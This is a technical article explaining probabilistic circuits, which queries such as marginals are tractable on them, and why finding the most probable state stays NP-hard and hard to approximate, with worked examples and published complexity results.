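# Queries that stay intractable on tractable probabilistic circuits

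## Probabilistic circuits and what it means for a query to be tractable

A probabilistic circuit is a model of a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. The model is a graph of weighted sums and products over simple distributions, and the best-known kind is the sum-product network. The appeal of a suitably built circuit is that a computer can calculate the exact probability that one variable takes a given value, with or without knowledge of the others, in about the time it takes to evaluate the model once.

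Few other expressive models allow this. A table of the joint distribution of two binary variables has four rows, but for a hundred variables it has 2^100, roughly 1.3 × 10^30, and the probability of one value of one variable (a marginal probability) is a sum over half of them. Compact models avoid writing out the table, but most still require the sum. Nobody knows a fast method that performs it exactly in every case for Bayesian networks, which give each variable a small table of probabilities conditional on a few others, or for neural generative models such as variational autoencoders. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, a habilitation thesis at Graz University of Technology, presents circuits as a trade in which builders accept constraints on the shape of the graph to make the sum fast. These constraints speed up only particular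 calculations. Finding the single most probable combination of values, or measuring how far apart two circuits are, can stay infeasible on a circuit whose marginals take a fraction of a second.

### Three kinds of unit

A circuit has input units, product units and sum units. An input unit holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, such as a coin flip with a fixed bias or a Gaussian. A product unit multiplies its inputs, and a sum unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs with non-negative weights. The root is the one unit that feeds no other. Its output for a complete state, meaning one value for every variable, is the probability of that state. A unit's scope is the set of variables it depends on, and the circuit's size is the number of connections between its units.

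A product unit over separate sets of variables treats those sets as independent. A sum unit whose weights add up to one is a mixture of its inputs. To sample from it, one draws an input at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then draws a state from that input.

A small circuit over two binary variables, X1 and X2, illustrates all of this. Its root is a sum unit over three product units A, B and C, with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each product unit multiplies one input unit over X1 by one over X2. In A, both variables are always 0. In B, X1 is always 1 and X2 is 1 with probability 0.8. In C, X2 is always 1 and X1 is 1 with probability 0.8. The circuit has six input units and nine connections, and it defines the following distribution.

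| State (X1, X2) | A (weight 0.4) | B (weight 0.3) | C (weight 0.3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The two variables are independent within each component, but the sum unit makes them strongly dependent in the whole distribution. Each variable equals 1 with probability 0.54, so the state (1,1) would have probability 0.29 if they were independent, but the circuit assigns it 0.48.

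### Why one upward pass gives a marginal

From the table, P(X1=1) = 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54. The circuit gives the same number without the table. We set every input unit over X2 to 1, because its probabilities for the two values of X2 add up to 1. We evaluate every input unit over X1 at X1=1, which gives 0 in A, 1 in B and 0.8 in C. The product units pass on these values, and the root computes 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54. The computation uses each connection once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the circuit.

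The shortcut works because summing over X2 passes through both kinds of inner unit until it reaches the inputs. At a sum unit, with weights $w_k$ and inputs $p_k$, the order of two summations does not matter:

$$\sum_{x_2}\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x_1,x_2)=\sum_k w_k\sum_{x_2}p_k(x_1,x_2).$$

At a product unit whose inputs share no variable, the factor without X2 is a constant and moves outside:

$$\sum_{x_2} f(x_1)\,g(x_2)=f(x_1)\sum_{x_2}g(x_2).$$

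Each of the two steps requires the graph to satisfy a condition. Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021) state both conditions formally in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations*, and the names of the conditions are now standard in the literature.

A circuit is smooth if all inputs of each sum unit range over the same variables. The running example is smooth, since A, B and C all depend on X1 and X2. A sum unit with weights 0.5 and 0.5 is not smooth if one input outputs 1 when X1=1 and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for X2. Its outputs over the four states are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2. An upward pass returns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 because it doesn't count the two values of the variable missing from each input. Multiplying each input by a unit that outputs 1 for either value of its missing variable makes the circuit smooth. In the upward pass, that unit contributes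 a factor of 2, which corrects the total. Any decomposable circuit can be smoothed this way in polynomial time, so Peharz calls smoothness a rather cosmetic property.

A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each product unit range over disjoint sets of variables. The running example is decomposable because each product has one input over X1 and one over X2. If a circuit is not decomposable, an upward pass can compute the wrong total. For example, a circuit for the formula "(X1 or X2) and (not X1, or X2)" can use one sum unit per clause. Each sum unit ranges over the three states, out of four, that satisfy its clause, and gives each state weight 1. A product unit multiplies the two sums, and its output is 1 exactly when the whole formula holds. Both of its inputs depend on both variables, so the circuit is not decomposable. The formula holds in two states, (0,1) and (1,1), so the correct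 total is 2, but an upward pass multiplies 3 by 3 and gets 9.

Vergari and colleagues describe the two properties together as sufficient and necessary for summing out any set of variables in a single pass. They are necessary only for this single-pass method, so a circuit that lacks them may still allow another fast way to compute a particular marginal.

Computing a conditional probability for a single condition of this kind takes little computation, because it is a ratio of two marginals. In the running example, P(X2=1 | X1=1) is 0.48/0.54, about 0.89. One can also build a circuit for the conditional distribution by keeping the graph, fixing X1 at 1, multiplying each weight by the probability that its component gives to X1=1, and dividing the new weights by their total. The weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0, 0.3 and 0.24, and dividing by their total, 0.54, gives 0, 0.556 and 0.444. Peharz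 proves that this works at every level of a smooth and decomposable circuit, and that similar passes compute means and covariances.

### Determinism, compatibility and structured decomposability

Other calculations need more structure. A circuit is deterministic (some authors write "selective") if, for any complete state, at most one input of each sum unit is non-zero. The running example is not deterministic because B and C both output 0.8 at the state (1,1). The same distribution also has a deterministic circuit, which is a sum unit over two products. One product fixes X1=0, has weight 0.46 and gives X2=1 a probability of 0.06/0.46, about 0.13. The other fixes X1=1, has weight 0.54 and gives X2=1 a probability of about 0.89. For any state, one of the two products is zero. Determinism lets a maximum pass through a sum unit as a summation does, which matters for MAP, the search for the most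 probable state. A stricter version, marginal determinism, does the same when some variables have to be summed out first.

Two smooth and decomposable circuits are compatible if their product units split the same variables in the same way. Vergari and colleagues allow the factors of a product to be rearranged to achieve this. A circuit is structured-decomposable if it is compatible with itself.

These properties always hold with two variables. There is only one way to divide X1 and X2 between two factors, so the running example is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit over the same pair, including itself. For a counterexample with three variables, suppose one circuit multiplies an input over X1 by a sum unit over X2 and X3 that puts half its weight on (0,0) and half on (1,1). Suppose another multiplies the same kind of sum unit over X1 and X2 by an input over X3. The top product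 separates X1 from the other two variables in the first circuit, and X3 in the second. The circuits cannot be rearranged to split the variables the same way, because neither sum unit's distribution factorizes. A sum unit over both circuits is therefore smooth and decomposable but not structured-decomposable.

If two circuits have matching splits, their product can be written as a circuit that is still decomposable. The product of f₁(X1)·g₁(X2) and f₂(X1)·g₂(X2) regroups into a factor over X1 and a factor over X2. Multiplying the running example by itself gives a sum of nine products, one for each pair of components. One upward pass through this circuit gives 0.3976, the probability that two independent draws from the distribution coincide, which matches the value computed from the table (0.40² + 0.48² + 2 × 0.06²). In general, the computation takes time proportional to the product of the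 two circuits' sizes. Without compatibility, no method is fast for all pairs of circuits, under standard complexity assumptions.

Sources define "compatible" slightly differently. Peharz uses it only for structured-decomposable circuits with identical structure and different parameters. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) requires both circuits to be structured-decomposable and to partition each shared scope identically. The wider definition of Vergari and colleagues also covers omni-compatible circuits. These are flat mixtures of fully factorized components, such as the running example, and they are compatible with any smooth and decomposable circuit over the same variables.

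### From arithmetic circuits to a common name

Peharz regards the arithmetic circuits that Adnan Darwiche described in 2003 as probably the earliest probabilistic circuits, and as basically equivalent to smooth, decomposable and deterministic ones. In 2011 Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos proposed sum-product networks as a generalisation. They learned these directly from data, allowed weights that do not add up to one, and replaced decomposability with a weaker condition called consistency. Peharz later showed that both relaxations gain very little. Any smooth and decomposable circuit has an equivalent with the same structure and normalised weights, and any smooth and consistent circuit has a decomposable equivalent that is larger by at most a factor linear in the number of variables. Other groups meanwhile worked on close relatives under names such as cutset networks and probabilistic sentential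 decision diagrams. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020) proposed the name "probabilistic circuits" for a common framework covering all of these in *Probabilistic Circuits*, an unpublished manuscript that they still list as incomplete. The name has stuck. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), for example, uses it as the ordinary term and assumes smoothness and decomposability throughout. In this vocabulary, a sum-product network is a smooth and decomposable circuit that need not be deterministic.

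### Tractable for which query?

A query is a question about the distribution that a model represents, stated as a computation. Choi and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that models the weather, the time of day and whether there is a traffic jam on each street. One driver asks for the probability that it rains and there is a jam on Westwood Boulevard, which is a marginal query. Another asks at which time of day a jam somewhere on the way to work is most likely. This query conditions on a logical event (a jam on at least one street on the route), sums out the weather and the remaining streets, and then maximises over time. The two queries use the same model but require very different computations.

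Choi and colleagues therefore define tractability for a class of queries on a family of models. The class is tractable on the family if every query in it can be answered exactly, on every model in the family, in time polynomial in the size of the model. Bayesian networks are tractable for the probability of a complete state, which takes one multiplication per variable, but intractable for marginals. Smooth and decomposable circuits are tractable for both. In the words of the manuscript, "tractability is a spectrum", and calling a model tractable is incomplete without naming a query.

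The definition measures running time relative to the size of the circuit, so a query can count as tractable even when the circuit is too large to store. Some distributions that a Bayesian network represents compactly need an exponentially larger circuit, and computing a marginal still takes time linear in the size of that circuit.

### NP, coNP, #P and NP^PP

Most of the negative results about circuits place a query in one of four classes of problem. One of these is NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets anyone check the answer quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of a logical formula's variables makes it true. The number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of variables, but anyone can quickly check that a given assignment satisfies the formula. The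 question "Does some state of this circuit have a probability above 0.45?" is also in NP. In the running example, the certificate is the state (1,1), and evaluating the circuit once confirms that its probability is 0.48.

For problems in coNP, "no" answers have certificates. For example, consider the question "Does every state have probability at most 0.5?" The answer is "yes" for the running example. A single state with probability above 0.5 would prove the answer is "no", but a "yes" has no obvious short proof, and on a large circuit the only evident way to be sure is to rule out every state as a counterexample. Claims that something never happens tend to have this form.

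The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. Marginals are often hard to compute because probabilities are weighted counts. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, show this link by building a Bayesian network from a formula. They turn each variable of the formula into a fair coin and add a variable for each logical operator. The probability that the top operator is true is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables in the formula. The yes-or-no counterpart of #P is the class PP, whose standard problem is to decide whether a majority of assignments satisfy a formula.

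NP^PP combines searching with counting. Its standard problem divides the variables into two groups and asks for a setting of one group under which most settings of the other satisfy the formula. Checking even a correct setting is hard because it requires counting. Park and Darwiche proved that finding the most probable values of some variables of a Bayesian network, with the rest summed out, belongs to this class. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) explains that NP lies within PP, and PP within NP^PP. Researchers consider it very unlikely that any two of these classes are equal.

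A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP; coNP-hard and #P-hard are defined the same way for coNP and #P. To prove a problem hard, one translates a known hard problem into it, as in the small example of the two-clause formula above. Any formula with three variables per clause can be translated into a circuit with at most seven states per clause and one product unit on top, and the circuit's total is the number of satisfying assignments. A fast method for computing the totals of all smooth circuits, decomposable or not, would therefore count the solutions of any such formula quickly. This makes computing marginals #P-hard on circuits that need not be decomposable.

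If a query is NP-hard on smooth and decomposable circuits, then no exact method is fast on every circuit of that class unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Almost nobody expects P = NP to hold. The theorem does not imply that any particular circuit is difficult. The running example has no determinism, yet one can find its most probable state by reading four rows. Larger models can also be easy. Park and Darwiche note that the standard algorithms for Bayesian networks take time exponential only in a measure of how tangled the network is, and solve many networks with reasonable resources although the general problem is hard. A hardness theorem also applies only to the class it is stated for. If a property such as determinism is added, the query may no longer be hard, because the circuits that encode difficult formulas may no longer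 belong to the class.

In practice, when a query is tractable on a class of circuits, an examiner knows before seeing the circuit that the query can be answered and roughly how long it will take, whereas on a hard class the examiner has to run a solver to find out.

### Exact, relative and additive answers

A query that is hard to answer exactly may still be possible to approximate efficiently, with a bound on either the additive or the relative error. An additive bound limits the error to a fixed amount, and a relative bound limits it to a fixed fraction of the true value. In the running example, the state (1,0) has probability 0.06. An additive error of up to 0.05 allows any answer between 0.01 and 0.11, whereas a relative error of up to 10 per cent allows only 0.054 to 0.066. The two bounds differ little for large probabilities. For a probability of one in a million, however, the answer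 zero satisfies an additive bound of 0.01 but has a relative error of 100 per cent.

When an event is easy to check on a given state, sampling can often estimate its probability to within a small additive error with little computation. To draw a random state from a smooth and decomposable circuit, one starts at the root, picks one input of each sum unit with probability equal to its weight, follows all inputs of each product unit, and samples from the input units reached. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, about 18,400 independent draws are enough for the observed frequency to be within 0.01 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the number of variables. An event with a probability of one in a million would most likely not occur in any of these draws.

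Relative guarantees are stronger because they require distinguishing zero from positive values. Park and Darwiche define approximation by a factor. With a factor of 2, for example, the answer must lie between half the true value and twice the true value. The answer must therefore be 0 exactly when the true value is 0. If a fair coin flip sets each variable of a formula, the formula is satisfiable exactly when it has a positive probability of being true, so approximating that probability within any factor decides satisfiability. They use this argument to show that approximating the best choice of values for some variables of a Bayesian network is NP-hard for every factor.

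Even without rounding error, an exact answer is exact only about the circuit, which usually stands in for some other distribution, such as the population behind its training data. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) examines which guarantees carry over to that distribution. If the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event) is at most 0.01, then every marginal of the circuit is within 0.01 of its counterpart. This additive guarantee does not imply a relative one, because the circuit may assign probability zero to an event that has probability 0.01.

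## Finding the single most probable state

MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the search for the most probable joint value of all unobserved variables. If e stands for the observed values and q for a joint value of the remaining variables, the query on a circuit with distribution p is

$$\arg\max_{q}\; p(q,e).$$

Dividing by p(e) would turn each value into a conditional probability without changing which one is largest. Choi and colleagues extend their traffic example by asking which combination of roads is most likely to be jammed on a Monday at 9:30. Many Bayesian network researchers call this kind of query MPE, for most probable explanation, and use "MAP" for a harder query that first sums out some of the variables.

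A smooth and decomposable circuit computes marginals quickly, but choosing the most probable value of each variable separately can miss the mode, which is the most probable joint state. Suppose that (X1, X2) is (0,0) with probability 0.4, and (1,0) and (1,1) with probability 0.3 each. X1 is more likely to be 1 (probability 0.6) and X2 is more likely to be 0 (probability 0.7), but (1,0) has probability 0.3 and the mode is (0,0).

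Observed and hidden variables don't make the problem harder on these circuits. *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Mei, Jiang and Tu, 2018) reduces the general problem in linear time to finding the mode of a smaller circuit over the query variables alone, using the same kind of reweighting that produces a conditional distribution. Any state within a given factor of the optimum for the smaller circuit is within the same factor for the original problem. The hard part is therefore finding the mode of a circuit with no evidence.

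### Replacing sums by maxima

An upward pass computes a marginal because summation can be pushed down through both sum units and product units. The max-product algorithm tries to do the same with maximisation. It replaces each sum unit with a unit that outputs its largest weighted input, and each input unit with the highest probability that unit assigns to any value. After the upward pass, it goes back down from the root, following the largest weighted input at each former sum unit and all inputs at each product unit. It returns the state formed by the most probable value at each input unit it reaches.

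In the running example, component A puts all its probability on (0,0), so its maximum is 1 and its weighted maximum is 0.4. Components B and C both assign their highest probability, 0.8, to (1,1), so each has a weighted maximum of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The maximum at the root is 0.4, so the algorithm returns (0,0). But the mode is (1,1), with probability 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48.

Product units cause no trouble here. If two factors share no variable, the largest value of f(x₁)·g(x₂) is the largest value of f times the largest value of g. The error arises at the sum unit, where in general only an inequality holds:

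$$\max_x \sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)\;\ge\;\max_k\; w_k \max_x p_k(x).$$

In the running example the left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.40. Keeping the sums and maximising only at the input units instead overestimates the probability of the mode, giving 0.4 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.88, because each component can be maximised at a different state. Together, the two fast passes place the probability of the mode between 0.40 and 0.88.

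Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, work out what max-product maximises on circuits of this kind. A sum unit can be read as a hidden random choice of one of its inputs. Max-product looks for the most probable route through the circuit, where a route is a state combined with a set of these choices. The state (0,0) has one route, through A, with probability 0.40. The state (1,1) has two routes with probability 0.24 each, but max-product compares each one separately with the route through A instead of adding them up.

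As a result, max-product tends to favour the simpler parts of a circuit. The running example can be regrouped, without changing the distribution, so that B and C sit under their own sum unit with weights of 0.5 each, and the root gives that unit a weight of 0.6. The branch with B and C now carries 60 per cent of the probability, but the best route through it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is still less than the value for A. A branch with many nested sum units divides its probability among many routes, so each route has a low weight. Peharz and colleagues call this the low-depth bias. The error also occurs on random circuits. In tests with 16 binary variables, max-product found the true mode for between 1 and 5 of every 100 sets of weights.

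Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche published the algorithm in 2006 for deterministic circuits, and Poon and Domingos applied it to sum-product networks in 2011. Choi and Darwiche (2017), in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits*, call this an oversight, because those networks lacked the determinism that makes the algorithm correct. Peharz and colleagues, who include Domingos, say the 2011 method searched over states and hidden choices together, then used the result to approximate the most probable state. They add that nobody had proved the method correct even for this joint search, and they supply the proof.

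### What determinism repairs

At a complete state, a deterministic sum unit has at most one non-zero input, so the sum of its weighted inputs equals the largest of them. The inequality above then becomes an equality, because swapping the order of two maximisations never changes the result. Choi and Darwiche explain this in terms of routes. In a deterministic circuit, each state with positive probability has exactly one route with a non-zero value, so the route with the highest value gives the most probable state.

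In the deterministic version of the running example, the best value is 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.40 in the X1=0 branch and 0.54 × 0.89 = 0.48 in the X1=1 branch. Max-product correctly returns (1,1). The same upward pass also shows that no state has a probability above 0.48, which has no obvious short proof on a general circuit.

Choi and colleagues show that max-product needs determinism to be correct for all weights. If the inputs of some sum unit in a graph can overlap, there are weights for which the algorithm computes the wrong maximum. With other weights, it may still return the correct state. If A had a weight of 0.2 and B and C had 0.4 each, max-product would return the correct state (1,1), but it would report its probability as 0.32 instead of 0.64.

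Decomposability, however, is a stronger condition than max-product needs. Choi and colleagues replace it with consistency, which lets the inputs of a product unit share a variable as long as maximising them separately can never give it conflicting values. Their example starts from a formula whose clauses have the form "Z or Z′", with no negations. Each clause becomes a sum unit with its own switch variable. The unit outputs 1 if the switch is 1 and Z is true, or if the switch is 0 and Z′ is true. A product unit multiplies all the clauses. The switches make the circuit deterministic, and its maximum is trivial to find because setting all variables to true satisfies every clause. Summing the circuit over all assignments counts the ways to satisfy the formula and pick one true variable in each clause, which is #P-hard. A circuit can therefore have an easy mode but hard marginals, as well as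 the reverse.

### A graph problem inside a mixture

Max-product does not always find the mode of a smooth and decomposable circuit, and no other method can do so in polynomial time for every such circuit unless P = NP. *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) gives the most direct proof, which starts from the maximum independent set problem. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and finding the largest one is NP-hard.

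Conaty and colleagues turn a graph with n vertices into a circuit in three steps.

1. Each vertex i gets a binary variable Xᵢ and a product unit Pᵢ over all n variables.
2. In Pᵢ, the input for Xᵢ always gives 1, the inputs for the neighbours of i always give 0, and the inputs for all other vertices are fair coins. If i has nᵢ neighbours, Pᵢ outputs 1/2^(n−nᵢ−1) at a state where Xᵢ is 1 and all neighbours are 0, and it outputs 0 everywhere else.
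3. The root is a sum unit over all the products. The weight of Pᵢ is 2^(n−nᵢ−1)/c, where c is the total that makes the weights add up to one.

Each product's weight cancels the probabilities of its fair coins, so every product that is non-zero at a state contributes 1/c to that state's probability. Two neighbouring vertices can never both contribute, because each requires its own variable to be 1 and the other's to be 0. The vertices that contribute at a state therefore form an independent set. Conversely, setting the variables of an independent set to 1 and all others to 0 makes each of its vertices contribute. The probability of the most probable state is therefore the size of the largest independent set divided by c.

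In a path of three vertices with edges 1–2 and 2–3, vertices 1 and 3 have one neighbour each and vertex 2 has two. The weights before normalisation are therefore 2, 1 and 2, and c is 5.

| State (X1, X2, X3) | P₁ (weight 0.4) | P₂ (weight 0.2) | P₃ (weight 0.4) | Probability | Contributing vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
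| (1,0,1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 and 3 |

The other four states have probability zero. The mode is (1,0,1), with probability 2/5, and the largest independent set is vertices 1 and 3. Max-product's answer on this circuit depends on how it breaks ties, because the weighted maximum of every product is 0.2. The same happens for every graph, because each weighted maximum is 1/c.

The circuit has n + 1 inner units and n² input units, so a computer can build it quickly. A fast method for finding modes would therefore also find the largest independent set quickly. The circuit is a tree of height two, where height is the number of connections on the longest path from the root to an input unit. Finding the mode is easy at height one, because the circuit is either a mixture over a single variable, whose values one can try in turn, or a single product, whose factors one can maximise separately.

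Peharz gave an earlier proof in his 2015 doctoral thesis, by a reduction from maximum satisfiability, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. Conaty and colleagues note that the original version was incorrect because it encoded clauses as products, and that Peharz published a correction in 2017. A product of input units is non-zero only if all its inputs are, so it can represent one way of satisfying a clause but not the whole clause.

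In 2016, Peharz and colleagues gave a different argument based on the naive Bayes model, in which a hidden class variable determines the distribution of several features that are independent given the class. Cassio de Campos had proved in 2011 that finding the most probable features with the class summed out is NP-hard. Summing out the class leaves a mixture with one component per class. This mixture is a circuit of height two, so finding the mode of such circuits is also NP-hard.

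Choi and Darwiche draw a general principle from this proof. If a type of circuit allowed both fast summing-out and fast maximisation, one could solve the problem that de Campos proved hard by summing out the hidden variables and maximising over the rest. So unless P = NP, no type of circuit that can represent naive Bayes models compactly allows both. Smooth and decomposable circuits allow fast summing-out, while deterministic circuits allow fast maximisation but can lose their determinism when a variable is summed out. In the running example, adding a variable Z that records which of A, B and C produced the state makes the circuit deterministic, and max-product then correctly finds the mode over all three variables, (0,0) with Z=A. Summing out Z makes B and C overlap again, so the circuit is no longer deterministic.

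### How close a fast method can get

A state approximates the mode within a factor f if its probability is at least 1/f of the mode's. Conaty and colleagues show that the best achievable factor depends on the height of the circuit. In the table, m is the number of inner units, s is the size of the input in bits, and ε is any fixed number with 0 ≤ ε < 1.

| Height | Factor that a fast method guarantees | Factor that no fast method guarantees, unless P = NP |
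|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (exact) | none |
| 2 | m − 1 | (m − 1)^ε |
| 3 or more | 2^(0.53·s) | 2^(s^ε) |

At height two, the interesting case is a sum unit over m − 1 components. Max-product finds the best state of each component exactly and keeps the one with the largest weighted value. The probability of the mode is a sum of m − 1 terms, one per component, and none exceeds that largest value, so the mode is at most m − 1 times as probable as the returned state. Max-product can reach this bound on a graph without edges, where setting every variable to 1 gives a probability of n/c, but the algorithm returns a state with probability 1/c if it breaks every tie in favour of 0.

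The independent-set reduction shows that one cannot do much better. The probability of a state is proportional to the size of the independent set it encodes, so approximating the mode within some factor also approximates the largest independent set within that factor. Earlier work had shown that, for any ε < 1, no fast method approximates the largest independent set within a factor of n^ε unless P = NP. Since n = m − 1 in this construction, no fast method can guarantee a factor of (m − 1)^ε for the mode either. With ε = 0.5, this factor is about 100 for a mixture of 10,000 components. Conaty and colleagues say the result excludes every sublinear factor, which is slightly too strong, since (m − 1)/log(m − 1) is sublinear but exceeds every such (m − 1)^ε once m is large.

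Adding one more level makes the situation far worse, and the proof has two stages. The first turns a logical formula with n variables and k clauses, each over three variables, into a circuit of height two. Each clause has seven satisfying assignments, and each assignment gets a product unit that fixes the three variables of the clause and treats all others as fair coins. A sum unit gives all 7k products equal weight. At any state, a satisfied clause has exactly one non-zero product and an unsatisfied clause has none, so the probability of a state is

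$$\frac{\text{number of satisfied clauses}}{k}\cdot\frac{2^{3-n}}{7}.$$

Adding the clauses instead of multiplying them keeps the circuit decomposable, and the circuit's maximum probability determines whether the formula is satisfiable. For a satisfiable formula with n variables and k clauses, the most probable state has probability M = 2^(3−n)/7. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no state exceeds M·(k − 1)/k. With 100 clauses, the two cases differ by only 1 per cent, so a rough approximation can't distinguish them.

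The second stage amplifies this gap. Conaty and colleagues make q copies of the circuit and multiply them with a product unit at the top, which brings the height to three. The copies share no variables, so the largest value of the product is the product of the copies' largest values. The mode of the new circuit has probability M^q if the formula is satisfiable, and at most M^q·((k − 1)/k)^q if it is not. With 100 clauses and 1,000 copies, the 1 per cent gap becomes a factor of more than 23,000.

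The gap must also grow faster than the permitted factor. The logarithm of the gap is at least q/k and grows in proportion to q. The size s of the whole circuit also grows in proportion to q, so the logarithm of the permitted factor 2^(s^ε) grows only like q^ε. For any ε below 1, a large enough q therefore makes the gap larger than the permitted factor. For ε = 0.5, about 0.48·k² copies for each bit in the size of one copy are enough, and for every fixed ε the number of copies needed stays polynomial. A fast approximation within 2^(s^ε) would then make it possible to decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, by running the approximation on the large circuit and checking whether the returned state is more probable than an unsatisfiable formula allows.

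For a circuit of any height, max-product finds a state whose probability is below the maximum by at most a factor equal to the product of the numbers of inputs of all sum units. The proof moves up the circuit. At a sum unit with d inputs, keeping only the largest input loses at most a factor of d. At a product unit, the losses of the inputs multiply. The inputs have disjoint scopes, so they share no sum units and the bound counts none twice. Conaty and colleagues then express the bound in terms of s, using the fact that a positive whole number d is never larger than 3^(d/3). The product is therefore below 2^(0.53·s), which, like the lower bound, is nearly exponential in s.

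A guarantee of this size is almost useless. Fifty independent copies of the running example, multiplied together, form a circuit over 100 binary variables with 50 sum units of three inputs each. Max-product returns the state in which every variable is 0. The mode sets every variable to 1 and is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as probable. The guarantee allows a factor of 3⁵⁰, about 7 × 10²³, so it ensures only that the returned state has a probability of at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰, far below the average state's 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. This example is still easy, because anyone who looks at the graph can solve each copy separately in four rows.

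Conaty and colleagues also propose a simple improvement, argmax-product. At each sum unit, it takes the best state found for each input and evaluates all of these candidates under the full sum. In the running example the candidates are (0,0) and (1,1), with values 0.40 and 0.48, so it finds the mode. The state it returns is always at least as probable as the root value that max-product computes, so the guarantee above also holds for it. For any r, there are circuits with r sum units on which its answer is more than 2^r times as probable as max-product's. However, its running time grows with the square of the circuit's size, while max-product's grows in proportion to the size. The lower bounds also apply to argmax-product. On the three-vertex path, it misses the mode if it resolves the fair coins as 0, because its candidates are then the three states with probability 0.2.

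Mei and colleagues independently proved the same bound of 2^(s^ε) with a shorter proof. De Campos had shown that in tree-shaped Bayesian networks no fast method can find the most probable values of some variables, with the others summed out, to within such a factor. Mei and colleagues convert such a network into a circuit whose size is at most a constant multiple of the network's. Summing out variables takes linear time on the circuit, so a good approximation on the circuit would contradict de Campos's result. A slightly larger ε makes up for the constant increase in size. They describe their proof as arguably much simpler but their result as weaker, because Conaty and colleagues obtain the bound for trees of low height. The proof by copying also shows where the difficulty increases, which the imported theorem does not. Exact solvers can still succeed on particular circuits, and Mei and colleagues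 present one that handled up to about 1,000 variables.

### Ordinary mixtures and ensembles

A mixture of fully factorised distributions, a standard statistical tool, is a circuit of height two. For example, a model might sort survey respondents into hidden groups and treat their answers as independent within each group. Finding the most probable set of answers within a given group is easy, as is finding the most probable combination of group and answers. But finding the most probable set of answers overall, across all groups, is NP-hard, and approximating it to within a factor of (m − 1)^ε is also hard.

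The same applies to averages of more elaborate models. Bagging, for example, trains one type of model on several resampled versions of the data and averages the results to reduce variance. If each member is a deterministic circuit, max-product finds that member's mode exactly. The average is still smooth and decomposable, so its marginals remain easy to compute, but its top sum unit is not deterministic because several members give the same state a positive probability. Conaty and colleagues point out that their bound therefore covers ensembles of deterministic circuits, and that the reduction also helps to settle the complexity of mixtures of trees, naive Bayes models and arithmetic circuits.

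The argument for height two also applies to an ensemble of K members. One finds the mode of each member, multiplies its probability under that member by the member's weight, and keeps the state with the largest product. That state is at least 1/K as probable as the true mode. The hard instances in the reduction have as many components as variables, so the theorem does not show that finding the mode of an average of five factorised distributions is hard.

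### What one gains and loses without determinism

Determinism makes the mode easy to find, but Choi and Darwiche give size as the main reason to build circuits without it. They prove that some family of functions has smooth and decomposable circuits of polynomial size, but that every deterministic circuit for these functions is exponentially large. The proof turns an arithmetic circuit into a logical one by reading sums as "or" and products as "and". A small deterministic arithmetic circuit would therefore yield a small deterministic logical circuit, and earlier work had shown that none exists for these functions. The theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any similar assumption. It also rules out a general method for making circuits deterministic with only a polynomial increase in size.

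Losing determinism affects not only MAP but also compilation, the process of converting an existing model, such as a Bayesian network, into a circuit that represents the same distribution. A deterministic circuit can always use the model's own numbers as its parameters, so a compiler only has to search for a good graph. Choi and Darwiche show that this fails without determinism, even for functions whose only values are 0 and 1. For example, the function that is 1 when X1 or X2 is 1 has a deterministic circuit that adds "X1 is 1" to "X1 is 0 and X2 is 1", with every parameter 0 or 1. A circuit that adds "X1 is 1" to "X2 is 1" outputs 2 at the state (1,1), because both terms are 1 there. To correct this, the two terms must sum to 1 at that state, and at least one parameter must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The compiler then has to search for parameters as well as a graph, and Choi and Darwiche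 knew of no compilation technique that did so.

Learning weights from data is also harder without determinism. For deterministic circuits, *Learning Selective Sum-Product Networks*, by Peharz, Gens and Domingos, gives a closed formula for the weights that make the training data most probable. Each training example takes a single route through the circuit, so the best weight for an input to a sum unit is the fraction of the examples reaching that unit that continue to that input. If routes overlap, the data doesn't determine which route produced an example, and the usual methods improve the weights step by step without any guarantee of reaching the best ones.

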